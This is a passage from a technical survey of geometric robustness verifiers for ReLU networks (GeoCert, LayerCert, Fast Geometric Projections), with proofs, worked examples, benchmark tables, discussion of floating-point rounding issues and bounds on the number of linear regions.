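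GeoCert computes nine facet distances, one for each pair of neighbouring regions. It computes the distance to the inner part of the top-right quadrant twice, once from each side, and reaches the outer part three times. LayerCert needs only six distances: three between quadrants and one inside each of the three quadrants that the second layer cuts. It doesn't have to recompute the distance to the top-right quadrant from another neighbour, because a region's distance is the same through any neighbour that is at least as close to $x$.

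LayerCert's programs are also smaller. A program for moving between two first-layer regions needs only the first-layer constraints, while GeoCert's programs always include the constraints of all layers. In a network with three layers of 20 units, GeoCert checks up to 60 neighbours for each region. LayerCert checks 20 at each level, and all the regions under one parent share the work done at the levels above. Lim and colleagues prove that each program LayerCert solves can be matched to a different one that GeoCert solves, and that LayerCert's program has the same constraints or fewer. The proof assumes that both methods order the search by the same convex distance and that no region is exactly as far away as the nearest decision boundary.

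### Pruning and warm starts

Partial patterns also let the search discard many regions at once. Before moving down from a partial region, LayerCert can compute a lower bound on the lead of class $c$ over the part of the region inside the ball of radius $U$. It does this by interval arithmetic, with the units of the earlier layers fixed in their known states. If the lower bound is positive, the search can discard the region and all its descendants.

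The second improvement uses CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the layers. For a rival class $s$, CROWN produces an affine function $\underline{g}$ that is never larger than $f_c - f_s$ inside the ball. Any decision boundary in the ball, where $f_c - f_s = 0$, must therefore lie in the half-space $\underline{g}(z) \le 0$. LayerCert starts its search at the point of that half-space nearest to $x$ instead of at $x$, and ignores facets entirely outside the half-space. This "warm start" works much like GeoCert's Lipschitz priority but keeps the objective convex, so each facet still needs only one program.

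Lim and colleagues tested the methods on twelve small networks that separate 1s from 7s, using 100 images for each. The searches stopped at l-infinity radius 0.3 or l2 radius 3 if they had not found a decision boundary by then. The results for three hidden layers of 20 units are:

| Method | l-infinity programs | l-infinity time | l2 programs | l2 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCert, distance priority | 3,298 | 212 s | 96.0 | 6.21 s |
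| GeoCert, Lipschitz priority | 1,055 | 90.2 s | 51.0 | 3.58 s |
| LayerCert, basic | 1,618 | 62.5 s | 53.7 | 2.03 s |
| LayerCert, pruning and warm start | 613 | 22.6 s | 41.3 | 1.61 s |

The full LayerCert is 9.4 times faster than the simpler GeoCert in l-infinity and 3.9 times faster in l2. The Lipschitz version of GeoCert is the fairer comparison because it also uses bounds on the scores, and the full LayerCert is 4.0 times faster than this version in l-infinity and 2.2 times faster in l2. Basic LayerCert solves more programs than Lipschitz GeoCert in both norms but takes less time because its programs are smaller and simpler.

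Most of the basic version's reduction in linear programs comes from the hierarchy. When Lim and colleagues let LayerCert compute the distance to the same pattern more than once, as GeoCert does, it needed 1,988 linear programs on this network instead of 1,618, still far fewer than GeoCert's 3,298.

The l2 searches need far fewer programs than the l-infinity ones, probably because a box that reaches the nearest decision boundary has distant corners and so intersects many more regions than a ball does. Interval pruning made no difference in l2 on this network, and the whole reduction from 53.7 to 41.3 came from the warm start. The interval calculation starts from the smallest box around the ball, and for any l2 radius above 1 that box contains every possible image.

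### Solver failures and timeouts

The l2 times are less reliable than the program counts. Lim and colleagues replaced the commercial solver in GeoCert's code with open-source ones, and the two fastest of these often failed on quadratic programs, so the code had to use a much slower backup. GeoCert averaged 305 seconds per image for 65 quadratic programs on a network with five layers of 20 units, but only 10.7 seconds for 71 programs on one with two layers of 50 units. The size of the programs cannot explain this thirtyfold difference in time per program. Because LayerCert solves fewer programs, it has fewer chances to run into a solver failure, so the l2 times exaggerate its advantage.

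Timeouts distort the results in the other direction, because Lim and colleagues recorded 1,800 seconds for any search that had not finished by then. This understates the true time, most of all for the slower method. Timeouts also make the program counts misleading, because a faster method solves more programs before time runs out. On the network with three layers of 50 units, where every method timed out on at least one image in l-infinity, basic LayerCert solved an average of 3,132 programs and GeoCert only 1,567, even though LayerCert's average time was shorter (240 seconds against 410).

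Both methods soon reach their limits. For networks with 160 to 300 hidden units, Lim and colleagues show the searches' progress on ten images per network that no method could finish in half an hour. They left a comparison with MIP and other branch-and-bound verifiers to future work, so their results do not show whether LayerCert outperforms MIP, which had beaten GeoCert. When Fromherz and colleagues later tested projections against exact verifiers, they chose GeoCert and MIP rather than LayerCert.

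## Search by projection instead of optimisation

GeoCert and LayerCert solve a convex program to find the distance from the input to a facet. Fast Geometric Projections (FGP; Fromherz et al., ICLR 2021) instead uses the distance to the hyperplane containing the facet, which the dual-norm formula gives with a dot product and a division. This distance is never larger than the distance to the facet, so a search that relies on it cannot miss a region it needs to visit. However, a decision hyperplane can pass close to the input at a point where the network has no decision boundary, and FGP may then return "unknown".

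### The algorithm

FGP takes an input $x$ of class $c$ and a fixed radius $\varepsilon$:

1. Run the network on $x$ to get its activation pattern, and mark the pattern as visited.
2. Compute the pattern's activation constraints and the hyperplanes where another class ties with $c$. Put every one whose hyperplane is at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$ into a queue.
3. Take an item from the queue. If it is an activation constraint, flip its unit. If the resulting pattern is new, mark it as visited and repeat step 2 for it.
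4. If the item is a decision boundary, project $x$ onto its hyperplane and run the network on the projection $p$. If $p$ has another class or lies exactly on a tie, return "not robust" with $p$ as the adversarial example. Otherwise return "unknown".
5. If the queue is empty, return "robust".

For l2, the projection onto the hyperplane $w \cdot z + b = 0$ is

$$p = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

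If the network assigns $p$ to another class, $p$ is an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, even if it lies outside the region the hyperplane came from.

The search always ends because there are finitely many activation patterns and FGP visits each at most once. FGP is incomplete because it can return "unknown". *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), notes that many incomplete verifiers cannot distinguish non-robust inputs from undecided ones. FGP, by contrast, provides an adversarial example whenever it returns "not robust".

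The order of the queue does not affect correctness, so FGP handles decision boundaries before activation constraints because any decision boundary ends the search. It also processes the patterns of 10 to 100 items at a time as one batch on a graphics processor, which Fromherz and colleagues found up to twice as fast on large examples. The first-layer hyperplanes are the same in every region, so FGP needs to compute their distances from $x$ only once per image.

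Because FGP uses these easily computed distances, it visits patterns that GeoCert would skip. A hyperplane can pass within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ while its facet lies farther away, and a redundant constraint has no facet. FGP flips the unit in both cases without checking that the new region exists. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, check this by solving a linear program for each constraint. They warn that contradictory patterns, which no input can produce, can be common when a network has many more units than inputs. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units has only 91 regions in the square they study, out of about a million possible patterns.

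### Runs on the two-unit network

The network from earlier sections has $g(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 2)$ and assigns the origin to class A. For an l2 radius of $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the only hyperplane close enough to enter the queue from the region around the origin is $x_1 = 0.5$, at distance 0.5. Flipping its unit gives the pattern with both units on, where the decision boundary is $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$, which is too far away at distance 0.894. Only $x_1 = 0.5$ enters the queue from this region, and it leads back to the first one. The queue is then empty, so FGP returns "robust" after searching two regions.

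With $\varepsilon = 0.95$, the second region's decision boundary does enter the queue. The projection is $(0.8, 0.4)$, where $g = 0$, so FGP returns "not robust".

With $\varepsilon = 1.1$, FGP would find the decision boundary $x_2 = 1$ in the first region and return $(0, 1)$ without examining the second. A nearer adversarial example exists, but FGP can answer the yes-or-no question without finding it.

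The point $(0.6, 2)$ shows how FGP can fail. Both units are on at this point and $g = 2 - 2x_1 - x_2 = -1.2$, so the network assigns it to class B. The hyperplane $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$ is $1.2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.537$ away, and the point's projection onto it is $(0.12, 1.76)$. The projection lies outside the region because $x_1 < 0.5$, where the first unit is off. The true value of $g$ there is $3 - 3.76 = -0.76$, so the class is still B. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, FGP returns "unknown".

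The network is robust at this point. The nearest point on the real decision boundary is its corner at $(0.5, 1)$, at distance $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.005$. FGP computed the distance to a part of the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$ that does not separate the classes.

### Why a "robust" answer is correct

The point $p$ is itself the proof of a "not robust" answer. Now suppose that FGP returns "robust" although some $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ belongs to another class. Every point on the segment from $x$ to $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Since activation regions are convex, the segment passes through a finite sequence of them, $R_0, R_1, \dots, R_k$, and never returns to one it has left.

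FGP must have visited all of these regions. It starts in $R_0$. Suppose it has visited $R_i$, and let $y$ be the point where the segment leaves $R_i$. Some unit switches at $y$, so $y$ lies on that unit's hyperplane, and the distance from $x$ to the hyperplane is at most $\|y - x\| \le \varepsilon$. FGP therefore added that hyperplane's constraint to the queue. It returns "robust" only after emptying the queue, so it flipped the unit and reached $R_{i+1}$.

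Class $c$ has the highest score at $x$ but not at $x'$. Because the scores are continuous, the segment contains a first point $t$ where $c$ ties with another class. This point is in one of the visited regions, where the affine formulas are exact, so it lies on a decision hyperplane that FGP computed. The distance from $x$ to that hyperplane is at most $\|t - x\| \le \varepsilon$, so FGP also added this decision boundary to the queue. Once FGP processes a decision boundary, it returns "not robust" or "unknown", which contradicts the answer "robust".

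Fromherz and colleagues use the same argument, except that they look for the decision boundary in the region that contains $x'$. The first tie may lie in an earlier region, but the conclusion still holds because FGP has visited the earlier regions too.

### Segments that cross several hyperplanes at once

The proof assumed that units switch one at a time. So does the published proof, which defines a path as a sequence of regions whose neighbouring patterns differ in exactly one unit. But a segment can pass through a point where several units switch at once. In the two-unit network, the segment from the origin to $(1, -4)$ reaches such a point at $(0.5, -2)$, where both units switch and it passes directly into the diagonally opposite region.

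For weights in general position, moving $x'$ slightly avoids the crossing point. This fails when several units share a hyperplane, and it needs care when $x'$ is itself a tie. A better argument relies on FGP never checking whether a region is empty.

Let $y$ be the point where several units change state, so their pre-activations are all zero at $y$. Suppose we flip these units one at a time, starting with the earliest layer. A unit with pre-activation zero outputs zero in either state, so flipping it does not change the value of any later unit at $y$. The next unit's hyperplane therefore still passes through $y$, which is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so that hyperplane enters the queue. Because earlier layers are flipped first, each unit's pre-activation already has the formula that holds beyond $y$ when we reach that unit. This formula cannot be constant if the unit changes state at $y$.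 FGP therefore reaches the region beyond $y$, although some of the activation patterns along the way may have empty regions.

The argument also applies to the hand-made network of Stargalla and colleagues, in which five units switch on the same line. FGP can cross that line because it keeps patterns whose regions are empty or flat. Adding a feasibility check to save time could therefore make FGP unsound on such networks, unless it also handled simultaneous switches.

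### How often projections mislead

There is reason to expect few failures like the one at $(0.6, 2)$ in high dimensions. Fromherz and colleagues start from the fact that the angle between two random vectors in $m$ dimensions differs from a right angle by only about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Suppose the normals of the decision hyperplane and an activation hyperplane meet at angle $\theta$. Projecting a point onto the decision hyperplane, a distance $d$ away, changes its signed distance to the activation hyperplane by $d\cos\theta$. If the normals are perpendicular, this change is zero, and the projection stays on the same side of the activation hyperplane. At $(0.6, 2)$ the cosine is 0.894, so a step of 0.537 moves the point 0.48 towards an activation hyperplane only 0.1 away.

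For MNIST, the typical cosine between random vectors is $1/\sqrt{784}$, or about 0.036. But in the narrow networks that FGP handles best, the normals should be less nearly perpendicular than this value implies. If the first layer has 20 units, the normal of every later hyperplane is a combination of the same 20 weight rows, so these normals lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, where the typical cosine is about 0.22. Trained weights are also not random. How often FGP returns "unknown" therefore has to be measured in experiments.

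One way FGP can reduce the number of "unknown" results is to record an inconclusive decision boundary and continue through the rest of the queue, in case it finds an adversarial example. This "full-queue" search can change "unknown" to "not robust" but never to "robust", because the inconclusive boundary remains unresolved. In a preprint, Fromherz and colleagues tested it on four networks, with 100 images each and a limit of 60 seconds per image. The basic version had returned "unknown" 38 times. Judging by the change in the totals, the full-queue search found adversarial examples for 20 of these and ran out of time on 7, leaving 11 unknown. They describe the effect on speed as minor, which is accurate for the two networks with 20 units per layer. With 40 units per layer, the median time roughly doubled, from 3.1 to 6.2 seconds on MNIST and from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds on Fashion-MNIST.

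The other remedy is to call a solver whenever a projection is inconclusive. This makes FGP complete but slower, though projection still settles most of the search. Fromherz and colleagues propose linear programming, since the region and its decision boundaries have linear descriptions. However, linear constraints cannot describe an l2 ball, so a complete answer for l2 generally needs a quadratic program like GeoCert's. A linear program is still enough in some cases. At $(0.6, 2)$, one that only tests whether the region contains any decision boundary would be inconclusive, because it would find the real piece that begins at $(0.5, 1)$. Adding the box of half-width 0.6 around the input rules that piece out, because the piece has $x_2 \le 1$ and the box starts at $x_2 = 1.4$.

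### Computing a certified radius

A variant of FGP computes a lower bound on the pointwise robustness instead of checking one fixed radius. The bound starts at zero. The algorithm takes constraints from a priority queue in order of their hyperplanes' distances from $x$, and each time it takes one at distance $d$, it raises the bound to $d$ if $d$ is larger. It returns the bound when it reaches a decision boundary, or $\varepsilon$ if the queue empties first.

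The correctness proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true at every step. The invariant is that the bound is at most $\varepsilon$, FGP has visited every region containing a point closer to $x$ than the bound, and no adversarial example is closer to $x$ than the bound.

When the bound rises to $d$, the search has already visited every region with a point closer than $d$. Otherwise, the segment from $x$ to such a point in an unvisited region would enter its first unvisited region through a hyperplane closer than $d$. The search added that hyperplane to the priority queue when it visited the region before the crossing, so the queue would have released it before the constraint at distance $d$, and the region beyond it would have been visited. No adversarial example can be closer than $d$ either, since the segment to it would cross a decision hyperplane that the queue would have released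 earlier.

The search must keep the largest distance so far as its bound, because distances can come out of this queue in decreasing order, which cannot happen in GeoCert. For example, if the search on the two-unit network starts at $(0, 2)$, in class B, it first takes the hyperplane $x_1 = 0.5$, which raises the bound to 0.5, and opens the region with both units on. That region's decision hyperplane, $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$, passes through $(0, 2)$, so the next distance is zero. The search ends there and returns 0.5, although the true distance is 1.

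From the origin, the variant returns 0.894, the exact distance. The bound is exact whenever the final projection is an adversarial example, because the invariant rules out any closer one. From $(0.6, 2)$, the variant returns 0.537, about half the true distance.

If time runs out, the current bound is still a certified radius. Unlike the basic version, the variant cannot process decision boundaries first, because its invariant depends on taking constraints in order of distance.

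### Speed and accuracy in l2

Fromherz and colleagues tested each verifier on 100 images per network, allowing two minutes per image. The l2 radius was 0.25, except for CIFAR-10. To make many images provably robust, they trained some of the networks adversarially at radius 2.5, ten times the test radius. For others, they used maximum margin regularisation or ReLU-stability training.

On an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 20 units, FGP took 0.012 seconds per image, GeoCert 10.99 seconds and MIP 97.02 seconds. FGP was about 900 times as fast as GeoCert and 8,000 times as fast as MIP. Its VRA was 0.82, and the true robust accuracy could be at most 0.84, which left at most two of the 100 images in doubt. Fromherz and colleagues obtained this upper limit by running 1,000 steps of a gradient attack on the correctly classified images that no verifier had decided, and counting an image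 as possibly robust if the attack found no adversarial example.

Depth made the search much harder. On an MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 20 units, FGP timed out on 37 images. On CIFAR-10, at the smaller radius of 0.1, it did certify most images for the convolutional network from the first section. That network's VRA was low, at 0.27, mainly because of misclassified images.

The preprint gives a full breakdown of the answers for four adversarially trained networks, with 60 seconds per image and FGP in its basic version:

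| Network | Verifier | Median time | Robust | Not robust | Unknown | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 units | FGP | 0.029 s | 87 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| | GeoCert | 4.84 s | 72 | 2 | – | 26 |
| | MIP | 47.97 s | 69 | 11 | – | 20 |
| MNIST, 3 × 40 units | FGP | 3.11 s | 50 | 7 | 16 | 27 |
| | GeoCert | over 60 s | 13 | 12 | – | 75 |
| | MIP | over 60 s | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 20 units | FGP | 0.035 s | 89 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
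| | GeoCert | 5.92 s | 84 | 8 | – | 8 |
| | MIP | over 60 s | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 40 units | FGP | 1.53 s | 65 | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| | GeoCert | over 60 s | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| | MIP | over 60 s | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |

FGP certified more images than either exact method on every network, so it lost far fewer certificates to incompleteness than the exact methods lost to timeouts. But it was already close to its limits at 120 hidden units. Doubling the width of the MNIST network made the median search about 100 times as long, and FGP left 43 of the 100 images undecided. The median times don't show this, because the median can be three seconds even when a quarter of the searches never finish.

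The comparison favours FGP in some respects. FGP ran on a GPU, while the kinds of solver that GeoCert and MIP depend on normally run on a CPU. Jordan and colleagues designed GeoCert to find the exact distance, which is harder than testing one radius. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a factor of several hundred.

Training affected FGP's speed as much as the choice of algorithm did. In the preprint, networks trained with maximum margin regularisation had no timeouts. For the MNIST network with three layers of 40 units, the median time of the full-queue search fell from 6.2 to 0.064 seconds, and the number of images proved robust rose from 50 to 83. FGP also handled a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units in 0.29 seconds, with 93 images robust, 6 not robust and one unknown. The Fashion-MNIST network with 20 units per layer became easier to verify but more fragile, as the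 number of images proved robust fell from 89 to 60 and the number for which FGP found adversarial examples rose from 9 to 31.

Fromherz and colleagues also timed randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. With 100,000 copies per image, it took about 4.5 seconds on these small networks. Its running time depends much more on the number of copies than on how the network divides the input space, so FGP's speed advantage disappears as networks grow.

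### Lower bounds on larger networks

For networks too large to search completely, Fromherz and colleagues compared the lower-bound variant with Fast-Lin, the fast bounding method of Weng and colleagues. FGP had 60 seconds per image, far more time than Fast-Lin needs. The preprint reports these l2 bounds on 100 Fashion-MNIST images:

| Hidden layers | FGP, mean | Fast-Lin, mean | Ratio of means | Fast-Lin as share of FGP, median image |
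|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 500 units | 0.124 | 0.078 | 1.6 | 33% |
| 5 × 500 units | 0.134 | 0.092 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 3 × 1,000 units | 0.083 | 0.021 | 4.0 | 3.5% |

The published paper gives the improvement as 3 to 25 times. This is closer to the improvement on a typical image (about 3, 1.4 and 29 times, based on the medians in the table) than to the ratio of the mean bounds (about 1.5 to 4). The two measures differ because the images on which Fast-Lin does well contribute most to its mean, while its bound is close to zero on many others.

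FGP ended at an adversarial example on four images, so its bound was exact for those images. Fast-Lin's bound was between 4% and 15% of the exact distance for the three images tested on the network with four layers of 500 units, and 0.8% for the one tested on the widest network. Weng and colleagues had found that their bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact distance, but only on networks with 20 units per layer. Four images are too few to estimate Fast-Lin's usual error on large networks, and these four may be unusual because FGP could finish on them.

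### The l-infinity version

Changing the norm in FGP means changing only the distance formula and the projection. The soundness proof applies to any norm.

The published paper compares this version with ERAN at radius 0.01. ERAN is an incomplete verifier that passes an over-approximation of the possible values through the layers. FGP also leaves some images undecided, but because a projection landed outside the region that produced it.

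In the preprint, Fromherz and colleagues report that FGP had a smaller advantage over constraint solvers in l-infinity than in l2, and returned "unknown" more often. They suspect that solvers work better in l-infinity because the objective is linear and interval bounds are more useful. They also suspect that the distance to a whole hyperplane is a poorer approximation of the distance to a facet in this norm.

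The geometry probably explains the poorer approximation. An activation constraint that depends on only a few pixels is nearly perpendicular, in the l2 sense, to a decision boundary that depends on all of them. The l2 projection spreads its change over the whole image, so it barely moves those few pixels, whereas the l-infinity projection moves each of them by the full distance and can easily push the point through the constraint. If all the weights are dense and random, the two norms differ by only about 25% in this respect, so the difference must come from constraints that concentrate their weight on a few pixels.

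The two-unit network has such a constraint, $x_1 = 0.5$. From $(0.6, 2)$, the l-infinity distance to the decision hyperplane is $1.2/3 = 0.4$, and the projection is $(0.2, 1.6)$, which still has class B. FGP would therefore return "unknown" at any radius from 0.4 up to the true distance of 1. The corresponding l2 range is narrower, from 0.537 to 1.005.

Fromherz and colleagues chose the radius of 0.01 because, they say, the box then has roughly the volume of the l2 ball of radius 0.25. This is wrong by an enormous factor. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions has volume

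$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(n/2 + 1)}\, \varepsilon^n,$$

the same expression that Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, uses to compare spheres with cubes. Here $\Gamma(n/2+1)$ is the factorial of $n/2$ when $n$ is even. Setting this equal to the box's volume, $(2r)^n$, with $n = 784$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gives $r \approx 0.018$. The difference between 0.01 and 0.018 may look small, but raised to the 784th power it makes the volume of the ball about $10^{207}$ times that of the box.

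The box also lies almost entirely inside the ball. Its corners are 0.28 from the centre, just outside the l2 radius, but a random point in the box is about 0.16 away. The l-infinity test at 0.01 therefore covers little that the l2 test at 0.25 does not, and the two tests are not equally demanding.

An earlier comparison, with Marabou, had a similar imbalance, but Fromherz and colleagues disclosed it. Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, does not support l2, so they gave it the largest box inside the l2 ball, with radius $0.25/28 \approx 0.009$. The l2 version of FGP was 1.4 to about 100 times as fast as Marabou on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, but it timed out on up to 27 of 100 images, while Marabou decided every image. Because Marabou searched a much smaller set, neither result shows which program is better at the same task.

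### Rounding errors

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. FGP decides whether to open a region by comparing $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$ with $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and rounding turns a distance of 0.2499999 into 0.2500001, FGP skips a hyperplane it should have crossed and could miss an adversarial example on the far side.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attack this formula in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision hyperplane is the exact certified radius, so any adversarial example inside the computed radius must result from rounding. Their method steps to the edge of the certified ball in the direction of the decision boundary and then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers. When they computed the size of the perturbation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the attack succeeded on more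 than half of random linear classifiers, on up to 23% of images for a linear MNIST classifier, and on up to 15% for an MNIST neural network with certificates from a bound-propagation verifier. It still sometimes succeeded, though less often, when they required the exact size of the perturbation to lie within the radius.

Subtracting a small constant from the certified radius is not a reliable fix. Jin and colleagues show that the error depends on the number of inputs and operations, and that some attacks still succeed after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and always rounds outwards. This would suit FGP well because it would need only a guaranteed lower limit for each distance. A distance that is slightly too small can only make the search visit extra regions or return "unknown". But the limits must also cover the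 errors in $w$ and $b$, which accumulate through the layers.

Exact solvers have the same weakness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed images that MIPVerify certified despite adversarial examples inside the certified l-infinity box. They dimmed ordinary images until the certificate only just held, then searched for tiny changes whose rounding errors flipped the class. They had to do this separately for each of several convolution implementations, because each rounds differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that the full-precision network is the wrong thing to verify, since the deployed program computes a slightly different function. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on Lipschitz bounds.

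Rounding errors in FGP matter most when someone chooses inputs or networks to exploit them. On ordinary test images, few hyperplanes should lie at a distance from the input that is within rounding error of $\varepsilon$. Still, a "robust" answer proves robustness only if the program accounts for rounding.

### Later uses and criticism

The hyperplane extensions that produce "unknown" also affect explanations of a network's decisions. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) use FGP's account of the geometry to explain why a network's gradient can be misleading. The gradient at an image may be perpendicular to a hyperplane that extends a distant piece of the decision boundary into a place where no boundary exists. They propose taking the gradient at the nearest real boundary instead. Finding the exact nearest point is NP-hard,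 so they run several attacks and use the closest adversarial example found. Their experiments include ImageNet networks, which are far too large for FGP to search.

Leino, one of the two lead developers of FGP, later explained failures like the one at $(0.6, 2)$ more generally. The inputs at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from a decision boundary form a flat surface where the boundary is flat and a curved surface around its corners. A certification method whose certified set always has flat sides on a piecewise-linear network therefore cannot certify every robust input. Leino proves this for a class of methods and applies it mainly to certificates from Lipschitz bounds.

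The theorem also applies to FGP without a solver. At each decision, FGP compares an l2 distance $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$ with $\varepsilon$. The inputs where the distance equals $\varepsilon$ form a pair of hyperplanes, so the set of inputs that FGP certifies has flat sides. The nearest part of the decision boundary to $(0.6, 2)$ is a corner, so the true robust set has a rounded edge at this point and FGP's set does not.

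The gap can be large in high dimensions. For a corner where $d$ perpendicular pieces meet, Leino calculates that Lipschitz certificates can reject inputs almost $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ from the boundary, and that nearly all the inputs they reject in the cube opposite the corner are robust. GeoCert and MIP do not have this limitation, but Leino notes that such exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. He proposes keeping Lipschitz certificates, which are fast to compute, and replacing the ReLUs with smooth activation functions, so that the network no longer has flat regions to search.

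## How the cost grows with the number of regions

GeoCert, LayerCert and FGP visit activation regions one at a time, so their running time is roughly the number of regions visited times the work per region. Lim and colleagues give this product as an upper bound for geometric methods, measuring work by the number of convex programs solved. The work per region grows moderately with the size of the network. In each region, GeoCert solves up to one convex program per hidden unit, while FGP computes one distance per hidden unit. The number of regions can double with every added unit, so it usually determines whether a search can finish on a given network.

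### One layer of hyperplanes

Suppose that $m$ hyperplanes in $n$ dimensions are in general position, so that no two are parallel and no more than $n$ pass through any point. They divide the space into

$$R(m, n) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}$$

regions. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last one is itself a space of $n - 1$ dimensions, and the $m - 1$ earlier hyperplanes cut it into $R(m-1, n-1)$ pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so $R(m, n) = R(m-1, n) + R(m-1, n-1)$. Starting from one region and no hyperplanes, this rule produces the sum. Gaines and Bi prove that the same step holds in deep networks, where a new unit in the last layer adds as many regions as its bent hyperplane has flat pieces.

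As Hanin and Rolnick point out, the sum's growth depends on how the number of hyperplanes $m$ compares with the dimension $n$. When $m$ is much larger than $n$, the sum is about $m^n / n!$, which is polynomial in $m$. When $m \le n$, it includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^m$. Image classifiers with narrow layers are in the second case. On MNIST, which has 784 inputs, a first layer of 20 units makes $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ regions. Training cannot change that number unless it makes hyperplanes line up exactly, but it can change where the regions lie.

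### The most regions a deep network can have

Depth can multiply the count. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) constructs networks whose layers fold the input space, so that many separate parts of it have the same output from a layer. A cut made by the next layer then appears in all of those parts at once. With $n$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of $w \ge n$ units, the construction gives at least

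$$\left\lfloor \frac{w}{n} \right\rfloor^{(L-1)n} \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{w}{j}$$

regions, which is exponential in the depth once $w$ is at least $2n$. For image classifiers the formula has little to add. With 784 inputs and layers of 1,000 units, $\lfloor w/n \rfloor$ is 1 and the count is no larger than for a single layer. Layers narrower than the input are outside the theorem.

An upper bound has to account for units that are off. Take two hidden layers of 20 units and at least 20 inputs. Of the $2^{20}$ first-layer regions, $\binom{20}{k}$ have exactly $k$ units on. In such a region only $k$ of the first layer's outputs vary, so the 20 second-layer hyperplanes can make no more pieces than they would in $k$ dimensions. The total is at most

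$$\sum_{k=0}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{20}{i} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{11},$$

or 56% of the $2^{40}$ possible patterns. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends this reasoning to any number of layers, and its bound is tighter than the earlier ones.

### How many regions networks usually have

Hanin and Rolnick argue that ordinary networks come nowhere near the maximum. To create many regions, a typical unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly across the input space. Its pre-activation would need either very large gradients or gradients carefully coordinated with its bias, and neither is likely at random initialisation. For a network with $N$ hidden units and $n \le N$ inputs, they prove that the expected number of regions that meet a cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

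$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!},$$

where $T$ is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula, except through $T$.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are random with a probability density, and no two are tied together, which excludes convolutions.
- The biases also have a density, even when all the weights and other biases are known, and that density is bounded.
- The gradients of the units have bounded moments at every input.
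- The cube is larger than some minimum size, which depends on the bounds for gradients and biases.

Training could break the bounds on gradients and biases, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training on MNIST. They used two-dimensional slices through the origin and two training images. The count began near $N^2/2$ and changed little over 20 epochs.

Gaines and Bi counted every region in small networks trained to separate clusters of points. As another check, the table compares their counts with the number of regions for a single layer with the same total number of units, and with the number that the folding construction proves is possible.

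| Inputs | Hidden layers | One layer, same units | Possible by folding | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 8 | 301 | 9,472 | 275 |
| 2 | 4 × 16 | 2,081 | 36 million | 2,128 |
| 3 | 4 × 16 | 43,745 | 1.4 billion | 54,900 |
| 5 | 4 × 16 | 8.3 million | 99 billion | 5.0 million |

The trained networks stay within a factor of two of the single-layer count, although folding would allow far more.

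The number of regions is still large for images. With 784 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and $T = 1$, the expected-count bound is about $10^{1205}$. If there are fewer units than inputs, the theorem's bound is $2^N$ per unit of volume, which is no better than counting every pattern. Two-dimensional slices can also understate the count. A slice through a network with three layers of 20 units has about 1,800 regions, while the first layer alone creates over a million in the full space.

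A network can also have few regions because it has learned little. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained small networks on randomly labelled points and listed every region in a bounded part of the input space. The number of regions fell sharply as they added points, and in the hardest cases the networks also failed to form useful decision boundaries.

### Only the regions near the input matter

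A search for a certificate has to examine only the regions that intersect the ball, so FGP usually took a fraction of a second on the MNIST network with three layers of 20 units, even though that network has a million first-layer regions.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because its program lists every region within a bounded set of inputs. One test network, which steers a simulated lunar lander, has 8 inputs and two layers of 64 units. If its weights are in general position, the first layer alone divides the whole input space into 5.1 billion regions. The bounded set intersects 734 regions of the full network.

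For a single layer, the number of regions in the ball depends on the number $k$ of hyperplanes that pass through it. They divide the ball into at least $k + 1$ regions, because each new hyperplane splits at least one existing region, and at most $2^k$. Maximum margin regularisation made FGP much faster because it pushes hyperplanes away from the data, so fewer pass through the ball.

The regions in a ball are many, but none is many steps from the centre. Qi and colleagues prove that a straight segment passes through at most

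$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} (w_\ell + 1)$$

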